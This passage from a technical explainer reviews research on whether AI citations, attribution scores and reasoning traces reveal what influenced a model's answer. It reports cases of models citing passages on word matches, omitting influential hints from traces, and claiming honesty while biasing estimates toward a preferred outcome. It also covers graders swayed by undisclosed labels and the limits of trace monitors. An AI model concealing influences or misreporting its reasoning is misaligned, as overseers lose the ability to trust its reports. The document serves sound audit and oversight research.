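- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in a different way.
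- If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

The first is hard to apply from the outside. If an auditor changes the guideline's threshold from 30 to 40 and the assistant still writes 30, it may have used the file before the change and its memory afterward.

The researchers ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document, and had the model answer again. The phrases averaged only two to four tokens, so they seldom stated a fact by themselves. When the altered document was a random one, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model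 had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The experiment measured how often Command R+ cited a document for a phrase that had been planted in it. It did not measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, though the paper's abstract describes the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have added the altered document while keeping the original citation. The rates also exclude the 30–37% of cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

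Interpreting these results as post-rationalization depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model cites a document that merely contains the phrase because it reached its answer first and then matched the wording to a source. The second is that adding the phrase does not change how the model reaches its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that testing the second would require examining the model's internal states.

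### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment and also measured how often the model would cite the altered document without the planted words. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and gave it five fixed passages per question. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original one.

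In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

The table compares the two experiments. Khan and Bhuyan's figures are in percentage points, with the control subtracted, and include only citations attached to the claim that supplied the planted words.

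| Document with the planted words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B, three Wikipedia datasets | Qwen2.5-7B, web dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 12% | 4–11 | 2 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 57% | 9–15 | 3 |
| Cited for another claim | 55% | 13–20 | 11 |

The control rate in the middle row is zero by construction. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and because this model always picked the most probable token, it would write its original answer again, which did not cite the passage for the claim. Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate for unrelated passages. This model and three others they tested cited unrelated passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

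The last row shows why a control matters. It counts a citation anywhere in the answer, and by that count the model cited the altered passage 79–90% of the time. The experimenters had chosen that passage because the answer already cited it, so the control rate is 100%. The high raw figure therefore reflects how they selected passages, and planting words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points. The stricter count in the table avoids this problem. Wallat and colleagues describe looking for citations of the same statement, so this problem may not apply to their 55%.

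Khan and Bhuyan summarize the middle row as roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. That fits two of the three datasets, but the rate on the third is about one in eleven. These rates are lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the experiments also differ in citation format, planted phrases and which answers they count, so the gap does not show that the smaller model cites more faithfully.

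Khan and Bhuyan point out another way to read the results. The model is instructed to answer only from the passages, and planting puts some of the claim's words in the altered passage, so citing that passage could be a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

They also suggest that finding the planted words in the plot summary would reassure a reader. It probably wouldn't reassure a careful one, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't identify his role or the film, so the citation fails the "according to" test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show how often a citation that does support its claim is unfaithful. It also doesn't rule out that the model took the answer from the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage.

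### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. With words planted in retrieved but uncited passages, the original model's rate on one Wikipedia dataset was 14.0%, and the agents' rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%. Across all four datasets, no agent was reliably better than the original. One agent, R-Search, was slightly worse on the web dataset, at 5.9% compared with 2.9% for the original.

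The rewards depend mainly on the answer, so citing the wrong passage doesn't lower an agent's reward. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points, but it could easily have missed a change of two or three. It also gave fixed passages to agents trained to run their own searches, and one agent declined to answer as many as half of the questions on one dataset. The results may differ for larger models or for agents that choose what to read.

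### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that control whether it adds a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied intermediate results from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to follow its answer with an opening bracket or a full stop.

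In one example, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the question asks for Uganda's capital. Copying the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. This representation seems to carry a signal that the same name appeared in the document. The representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences, though we would expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there.

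When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the relevant parts of the model by 20%, they restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Citing and answering therefore seem to be at least partly separate processes in this model. The main experiments used one small model and one short document at a time. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the two processes could still share some parts.

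### Rewarding citations that pass a removal test

Developers can also train a model to cite sources that influenced it. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by what happens to the statement's log-probability when they remove the cited sentences, and when they keep only those sentences. A good citation should produce a large drop in the first case and little or no drop in the second. Adding the two measures gives

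reward = log P(claim | cited sentences only) − log P(claim | context without the cited sentences)

The log-probability under the full context cancels out.

Claim 1 is that the patient's kidney function is 28. If the guideline, the medication list and the insurer's notice have no effect on the claim's probability, the log-probabilities in the earlier table give a reward of −0.10 − (−4.00) = 3.90 for citing both the lab report and the discharge letter. Citing only the lab report gives a reward of −0.12 − (−0.12) = 0, because the discharge letter contains the same number. The reward is therefore higher for citing every copy, even though the lab report alone is enough to support the claim.

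If the model knows the dosing rule from training, the reward for claim 2 is almost the same whether the model cites the guideline, the insurer's notice or nothing. The model's earlier sentences also stay in the context when the reward is calculated, so the reward can miss influence that passes through them.

Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to cite sentences by number. For each statement, the model proposed ten citations, and they kept the one with the highest reward. They then used 2,000 questions, with no new human labels, to train the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones.

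GPT-4o graded the citations on five sets of questions and documents, using F1, which combines precision and recall. The average F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with training alone and 79.1 with both. ContextCite, with 256 removals per statement on a related model, scored 68.9. Chuang and colleagues attribute the gap to ContextCite having to estimate every sentence's importance from scratch, while SelfCite only chooses among citations the model has proposed. Another possible reason is that the most influential sentences are not always the ones that best support the statement.

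The citations selected for training tended to be slightly longer than the rejected ones, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until both versions were equally long. Training with this step raised the model's HotpotQA score from 64.1 to 71.5, while training without it lowered the score to 60.5.

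SelfCite trains on a measure of how much the cited text influences the answer, but GPT-4o graded the results on whether the cited text supports the answer. The gains show that the citations became more useful to readers, but not how much more faithful they became. The training also did not teach the model to rely more on its documents, because the preferred and rejected answers differed only in their citations. The answers remained about as correct as before.

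### Exact quotations

Some products attach the exact source text to a claim. Anthropic's Citations feature for Claude models splits the supplied documents into sentences, which the model cites as it writes. The software then extracts the cited text from the document. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the citations are therefore "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. The programmer Simon Willison compares this to Deterministic Quoting, Matt Yeung's design in which quotations are exact copies that the model cannot alter.

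A guaranteed quotation proves that the words appear in the supplied document. This rules out invented sources and altered quotations, and lets a reader check the claim against the original wording. But the quotation may not support the claim. For example, the assistant could wrongly write that the guideline advises a lower dose below 60 while accurately quoting a sentence that gives the threshold as 30.

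Chuang and colleagues' tests suggest that gaps in support are common. In early 2025, they tested Anthropic's feature with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The feature had the highest average F1 score in their comparison, 81.3. On HotpotQA, the passages it quoted were nearly always relevant (precision of 94) but often did not cover the whole statement (recall of 62).

An exact quotation can also come from an outdated guideline or omit an exception stated in the next paragraph. And it does not show that the quoted source influenced the recommendation. If the insurer's notice led the assistant to recommend a lower dose, the assistant could still support every claim with an exact quotation from the guideline. To find out which files influenced the recommendation, an auditor would have to test the files the assistant did not cite as well as those it did.

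## How does tracing inputs differ from reading the model's reasoning trace?

The clinical assistant's reasoning trace might read, "Kidney function is 28, below the guideline's limit of 30. The patient takes the standard dose, so I should recommend a lower one." An auditor can read this without the many runs that attribution methods need, but it is the model's own account and can leave out the insurer's notice (E). Attribution methods measure the effect of an input, so an auditor can remove the notice and measure the change whether or not the trace mentions it.

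Researchers often treat reasoning traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at papers that used chain-of-thought, the research term for this step-by-step reasoning. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 such papers from one year presented chain-of-thought as a way to interpret models. Among 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

### Two routes from the files to the answer

A reasoning trace can affect the model's answer, because the model computes every later token from a context that includes the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting text into models' traces. One insertion argued for leaving Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The insertions shaped what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this influence.

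*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer. Information can pass through the reasoning trace or go directly from the prompt to the answer. Both routes are open because the files stay in the context while the model reasons. If the trace contains everything in the prompt that matters for the answer, someone who knows the trace learns nothing more about the answer from the prompt, and the direct route carries no information.

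Even then, a reader might not be able to tell which file mattered. Suppose the insurer's notice affects the recommendation only by leading the assistant to write at length in its trace about the dangers of high doses, without mentioning the notice or insurance. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the answer depends on the trace and whether the trace names what influenced the answer.

### Cutting or corrupting the trace

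Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its reasoning traces in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 traces per question. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer with no trace at all, the trace is probably what they call post-hoc reasoning, produced after the conclusion was settled.

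The results depended heavily on the task. On three sets of school science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model got 82–96% of these right without reasoning. On algebra word problems, where it got 28% right without reasoning and 43% with it, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. But a trace can affect the answer without making it more accurate. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than on any other set except algebra.

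In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake and let the model continue. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those people owned at least four. The original trace multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the options, so it was relying on the trace. However, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that a model fails this test if it ignores the mistake and answers correctly, even though we may want it to do that. For example, a hospital would want its assistant to recover from a miscopied kidney value.

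Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, and reworded the traces, which made little difference. The benefit of reasoning therefore seemed to come from its content, not from the extra computation or a code hidden in the wording.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on difficulty in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It used probes, small programs trained to predict a model's likely answer from its internal activity. On easy recall questions, the probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the trace could, but on difficult science questions the models seemed to reason genuinely. Using the probes to stop early saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

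*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) repeated the truncation test with probabilities, comparing how likely each final answer was given part of the trace with how likely it was given the whole trace. In nearly all of the models, the average probability rose as more of the trace became available, which indicates that the models were using it. The average can rise even if a model settled some answers early, so an auditor would have to repeat the test on the recommendation in question.

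### Can a reader tell which step mattered?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of single steps. At each step of a trace, they had the model write 50 new continuations and measured the share that reached the original answer. A step matters if including it changes this share. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark didn't change the share, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

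The two remarks look equally important on the page. Du and colleagues had language models pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the accuracy that the measurements allowed. A model trained specifically for the task did well on traces that ended in wrong answers but still missed most of the signal in correct ones. An auditor reading a trace will probably also struggle to identify the important steps.

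Du and colleagues also found that small models were on course for the correct answer from the first step in 61% of responses in "thinking" mode, compared with 24% without it. They conclude that thinking mode effectively solves more problems before the response begins. But every continuation included fresh reasoning, so being on course at the start shows only that the model reliably reaches the answer through some reasoning trace. Truncating the trace is a better test of whether the model needs one at all.

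### Planting something the trace should mention

Another kind of test adds a biasing feature to the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues compared similar questions that differed in such a feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the final answers, but none of the traces mentioned it.

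In an example inspired by that work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025, *Walk the Talk?*) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. The model's explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

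In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models by adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted it as influential if the model switched to that answer. In the 10,276 such cases, 69.7% of traces acknowledged the hint. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and it also depended on the hint:

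| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

These percentages are not a general measure of how far to trust a trace. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and updates to the model could explain the gap. Grading the same cases with a different automated method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

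In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An auditor who has only the final recommendation would miss most of these disclosures.

### Hints that arrive in files

A hospital's records would usually reach the assistant through tools, not in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani et al., 2026) tested whether this matters by giving 15 open models questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's own views. These signs appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. The researchers then checked the reasoning traces for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user.

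All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool result than when it came from a message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The wording was the same in both, so how clearly the text stated the preference can't explain the gap. Raw material also led to fewer disclosures than summaries did.

When told to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, seven models showed a smaller difference between messages and tool results, and four showed a larger one. In four of the seven, the difference shrank mainly because the models more often followed preferences in the user's message without saying so. Telling a model to "cite everything that influenced you" therefore doesn't replace testing.

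The study counted an answer as following the user's view if it took the user's side and the same model had taken no side without information about that view. Some answers might have taken the user's side by chance, so a missing disclosure does not always mean that an influence went unreported. A second automated judge found more disclosures in every model than the main judge did, but it reproduced the main differences.

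### When the model denies the influence

Recent commercial models often ignore simple hints, which makes hint tests less informative. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for influences that come from a model's own preferences. In one task, a user asks the model to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. A good cause receives a donation if the estimate is above a threshold, and a bad cause receives it otherwise. A second version of the prompt swaps the causes.

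A model that ignored the bet would give an estimate that helped the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 90% of runs, and GPT-5.6 in about 58%. Gemini often admitted taking the threshold into account, while Claude models often said they were giving an honest estimate and ignoring the bet. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, where a lower number helped the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million while repeatedly saying it was being honest.

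Betley and colleagues could measure the bias only over many runs, because an unbiased model also lands on the good side half the time. An auditor examining one recommendation likewise needs repeated runs with and without the suspected influence.

In another of their tasks, which more closely resembles an audit, coding agents graded a spreadsheet of answers. One column attributed the answers to different models, although a single model had written them all. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled as coming from more capable models, and their reports mostly gave no sign that they had used the labels. Someone reading the reports would have no reason to suspect that column, but changing the labels exposes its influence.

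### Comparing stated reasons with measured ones

Planted hints test influences that researchers chose in advance. Matton and colleagues compare all the main facts in a question with the reasons a model gives. A second language model lists the facts and writes versions of the question with one fact removed or changed. The model under test answers each version 50 times, and the researchers measure how far its answers shift:

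effect = Σ P(answer | edited) × log [ P(answer | edited) / P(answer | original) ]

The sum runs over the possible answers. Suppose removing a fact lowers the probability of "lower the dose" from 0.9 to 0.5, and "keep the dose" is the only alternative. The effect is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. The effect is zero if the probabilities don't change. When a question has several edited versions for the same fact, the method averages their effects. It also pools data from similar facts to make the estimates less noisy.

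The researchers then count how often the model's explanations present each fact as a reason. The faithfulness score, which is at most 1, is the correlation between these frequencies and the measured effects.

On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These models are now old, and the uncertainty ranges are too wide to rank them. The individual cases are more useful. One question described a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asked for the best long-term treatment. These are three of the facts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

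| Fact | Measured effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| She was alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| She refused further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The patient's mental state affected the model's answer more than any other fact in the question, but none of the model's explanations mentioned it. A doctor reading those explanations would have looked mainly at her vital signs and her refusal of treatment.

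This approach needs neither probabilities nor weights, so it works on commercial models. The model writes new reasoning on each run, so the measured effect includes any influence that passes through the trace. But the approach needs many runs, and the second model sometimes makes editing errors. Related facts can also cause problems, much as the duplicate kidney values in A and B do.

### Checking a search agent's trace against what it found

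In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose three checks on the trace of an agent that searches for documents, as part of a training method called VERITAS. The checks test whether the agent's reasoning justifies the search it runs next, whether its reasoning after a search reflects what the search found, and whether the final answer follows from its last piece of reasoning.

They applied these checks to agents that other researchers had trained by rewarding correct answers. On HotpotQA, Search-R1's searches followed from its reasoning 82% of the time, but its reasoning reflected the retrieved text only 56% of the time, according to a language model acting as judge. In another version of Search-R1, trained with an added reward for correct formatting, the reasoning reflected the retrieved text 24% of the time. That agent often searched again without discussing what it had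 just read.

Yet both versions answered about 43–44% of the questions correctly, compared with 18% for a baseline that answered from memory, so the version that wrote less about its documents was presumably still using them. The absence of a document from a trace's discussion is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it.

VERITAS adds rewards for passing the second and third checks. With a reward for the second check, the average share of reasoning that reflected the retrieved text rose from 61% to 70% over seven datasets, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. However, the same grading model supplied the training reward and measured the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to score well with that grader. The grader's judgments matched a human's on 91 of 100 examples. The checks measure whether one step supports the next, not whether the document influenced the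 answer.

### The case for reading traces

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A model computes many things at once, and a short text has to omit most of them. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small open models, whose traces omitted influential hints at least 80% of the time, and examined how the unmentioned hints affected the models.

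Their method separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the trace. Applied to the insurer's notice, the auditor would generate one trace with the notice in the context and one without it, then combine the traces and files in different ways. Suppose "lower the dose" has these probabilities:

| | Trace written without the notice | Trace written with the notice |
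|---|---|---|
| Notice absent | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Notice present | 0.35 | 0.83 |

Adding the notice while keeping the old trace raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.05. Switching traces while leaving the notice out raises it from 0.30 to 0.80, an indirect effect of 0.50. In this case, the notice affects the recommendation almost entirely through the trace, even if the trace never mentions insurance. Removing the notice but keeping the trace it produced would lower the probability by only 0.03, so most of the notice's effect would be attributed to the reasoning.

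For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in every combination of model and task, even though the traces did not mention the professor. This is good evidence that the traces influenced the answers. But an auditor needs to know that the professor's opinion mattered, and can't learn that from these traces.

They also sampled up to 16 traces for each question. With 16, one model's chance of mentioning the professor at least once rose to nearly 90%, but the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra traces hardly helped with the two other hints, which gave the answer in the question's metadata or marked it with black squares. An auditor could use extra traces to find influences worth testing, but a disclosure in another run does not make the original trace complete.

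The strongest evidence that traces are informative comes from tasks that a model cannot do without them. METR, which evaluates AI models, regards a trace as a scratchpad that should be most informative when the model needs it. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), researchers gave models clues to the answers of math problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from obvious hints to puzzles that the model could solve only by writing out steps.

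In 21,272 runs where the clue required written steps, the researchers found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue in its trace. This standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace passes even if the model writes that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2 and later adds 7. The reader can follow the calculation but is misled about where it came from. On the stricter test of whether they mentioned the clue, models were unreliable even with complex clues.

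METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the trace, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where the model had used one and 96.2% of the cases where it hadn't. It did about as well when the clue was so simple that using it required no reasoning. A trace that reaches the right answer without solving a very hard problem is presumably easy to recognize.

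Most recommendations contain no such giveaway. The files fully justify lowering the patient's dose, so a sensible trace would look the same whether or not the insurer's notice changed the recommendation. Gema and colleagues' test is closer to this situation, and their monitor did much worse. Given one answer that followed the user's views and one that did not, it would rank them correctly about 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the trace improved this by at most two points when the information was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool.

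By METR's argument, an auditor can rely more on a reasoning trace when the recommendation combines many records in a long calculation. A model can compare 28 with 30, or be swayed by an insurer's notice, without writing out any reasoning.

Traces can also contain information that input scores do not measure. A score could show that the bet in the giraffe question raised an estimate, but Qwen3.6's trace also included the statement that it should aim above the threshold to support the good cause. Even Claude's trace, which contained a denial of bias, included the 54 million estimate it had abandoned. The clinical assistant's trace might show that it considered stopping the drug and why it rejected that option. An auditor who scores only the final advice would miss this.

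### What the auditor gets to see

These benefits depend on access to the trace. Anyone running an open model can save the full text, but Betley and colleagues had only summaries for most of the commercial models they tested. Asking the model for its reasoning may not help. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning in 99 of 100 such requests. No other model in that comparison did so.

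Summarizing a reasoning trace can also change the evidence. Betley and colleagues obtained some raw traces from Claude Opus 4.8, which almost never acknowledged the bet's influence. The summaries looked more faithful because they sometimes left out claims of honesty and sometimes attributed an effect to the bet when the raw trace had not. An auditor should therefore record whether a trace is raw or summarized before treating anything in it as an admission or a denial.

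| | Reasoning trace | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | The steps, aims and rejected options that the model wrote down | How much a claim's probability depends on an artifact, under a stated comparison |
| What it can miss | Influences the model did not write down, and which written steps mattered | The model's aims and rejected options, and influence through the trace if the trace stays fixed |
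| What it requires | The full trace from the original run | The original context, plus repeated runs or access to the model's internal computation |

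## When do attribution scores mislead, and how can they be checked?

Some attribution scores are bad estimates, but even a correct score can mislead a reader who thinks it measures something else. This mistake is especially likely when a file repeats information the model already has. For example, the guideline excerpt (C) can score close to zero on claim 2, the dosing rule, even though it fully supports the claim.

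### Teaching a model what its files say

Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely be sure what a model has learned. Trinh and colleagues therefore gave Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B extra training on one collection of cybersecurity texts and held back another. When the models answered multiple-choice questions without any passages to read, the extra training raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

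For each of 1,987 questions, they then built a context of six passages, three from the training texts and three from the held-back texts. GPT-4o joined the passages into one smooth document and recorded where each began. Four methods scored the passages: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and a version of TokenShapley that compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context.

After the extra training, scores from the first three methods fell, while TokenShapley's hardly changed. The rankings changed too. Trinh and colleagues compared each method's rankings before and after training with a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, and two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.32, so the lowest results are close to chance. Some of the change may be unrelated to the passages,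 because extra training alters a model in other ways and the study had no comparison model trained on unrelated text.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to tell where the knowledge came from. They used each method's scores to label every passage "context" or "training". For AttriBoT, for example, a passage counted as "context" if it had at least an equal share of the positive scores. The labels were right about half the time, as guessing would be, and the best result was 52%.

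This test labeled passages by whether the model had seen their text in training, whereas removal scores measure whether a passage influenced the answer. The test used only questions that the model could answer without any passages after the extra training, so removing even a held-back passage might not have changed the answer. The result is still a good reason not to use attribution scores to sort passages by origin.

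### Is a near-zero score an error?

Trinh and colleagues distinguish between what a passage's text contributes and what the knowledge it carries contributes. In their view, a faithful method should rank a supporting passage the same whether or not the model has also learned its content. By that standard, C's near-zero score is an error.

The score is correct as a measure of influence, because the model would have made claim 2 without C. Learning the rule changed the effect of removing C, so a removal score that stayed the same afterward would be wrong.

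The mistake is to conclude that C is irrelevant or that the model ignored it. Removing C shows that the model could do without the file, not that it did. Suppose the auditor tries more than one comparison and gets these results for claim 2:

| Context | Log-probability of the original claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five files | −0.10 | 90% |
| All files except C | −0.13 | 88% |
| Only the user's question, which names the drug | −0.16 | 85% |
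| All five files, with C's threshold changed from 30 to 40 | −4.00 | 2% |

C's leave-one-out score is only 0.03. Duplication of C in another file can't explain this, because the model still writes the rule when it has no files (third row). When the file and the model's memory disagree, the model follows the file (last row). Removing C therefore has almost no effect, but replacing it with a different guideline has a large one. The second comparison matters more to a hospital concerned about revised guidelines. If the model had kept writing 30, that would have been a warning that it might not follow the next revision.

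Even the last row doesn't show whether the model used C in the original run, when the file and its memory agreed.

### Looking for the source inside the model

Brink and colleagues tried to detect the source from the model's internal activity. They built examples in which the model had only one source for a name, deleting the name from the passage if the model could recall it without help and leaving it in otherwise. They then trained a probe to distinguish the two cases using the model's activity as it answered.

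The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording revealed some of the answer but not most of it. Without further training, the probe was also 92% to nearly 100% accurate on two other sets of questions.

The probe's score fell to 0.72 when the researchers chose questions the model could answer from memory and paired them with unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer's words. The probe therefore seems to react partly to whether those words are in the context. When the passage and the model's memory were each enough to answer the question, the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the passage. If that is right, models often take an answer from a file even though removing the file wouldn't change the answer. But nobody knows the true source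 in those cases, and the passages always contained the answer's words, so the probe may have been reacting partly to them.

To use the probe, an auditor also needs the model's weights and must train it again for each model. The probe struggles with text that contains no clear name to examine, and it doesn't identify which file the model used.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) compares several methods, on six models, for telling whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory. Each score is the chance that a method correctly ranks an answer from context against one from memory, so guessing scores 0.5. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed token with and without the context scored 0.79. The same comparison over the whole sentence scored 0.67 to 0.70, and methods that score whole passages, including leave-one-out, scored 0.59 to 0.67. Tokens that don't depend on the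 context probably dilute the signal. To find out whether claim 2 came from memory, an auditor should therefore focus on the token "30".

### Tracing a claim to the training data

If the files don't explain a claim, the auditor may want to know where the model learned it. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how an output would change if a training document had been given slightly less weight. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied them to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Single documents often had much more influence on factual answers than on answers that required reasoning. An auditor therefore has a better chance of finding a training source for a remembered dosing rule than for the inference that this patient's dose should be lower.

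In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) consider influence functions too computationally demanding for models trained on trillions of tokens. Their tool looks for exact matches instead. It uses a sorted index of all 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of OLMo, a fully open model. From each position in an answer, the tool finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training data. It keeps the runs that are long and unusual, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found training documents with the same words.

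Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output or supports it. Still, if the tool found the guideline's exact sentence in the training data, an auditor would have reason to suspect that C scored low because the model had already learned the rule in training. Finding no match would be weak evidence against this, because the model could have learned the rule from a paraphrase. The search also requires the full training data, so a hospital using a commercial assistant would depend on the provider.

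Good results on tests of training-data tracing can also mislead. According to *DATE-LM* (2025), earlier benchmarks for tracing facts often used supporting documents that shared many words with the query, so a simple keyword search could do well on them without measuring influence.

### Planted evidence and other checks

The most direct way to check an attribution method is to plant evidence in a known place. If an invented access code appears in only one sentence of a long file, a sound method should point to that sentence. Several of the tests described earlier work this way, including those with hidden keys. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) plants one, two or five facts, because a method that finds a single fact may miss some when there are several.

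An auditor can do the same with the files under investigation. For instance, they could give the drug in file C an invented name and a threshold of 37, confirm that the model now writes 37, and see whether the method ranks C first. Planting the number in two files would test how the method handles duplicates. But the model can't have memorized invented facts, so passing this test is only weak evidence that the method will work on a well-known guideline.

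Another check is to use the scores to predict the effects of removals that the method has not yet seen. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether the order of those effects is predicted correctly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds on this idea by defining scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. With five files, an auditor can run all 32 combinations and compare the results with the predictions. The linear weights fitted earlier to the lab report (A) and the discharge letter (B) would fail this check.

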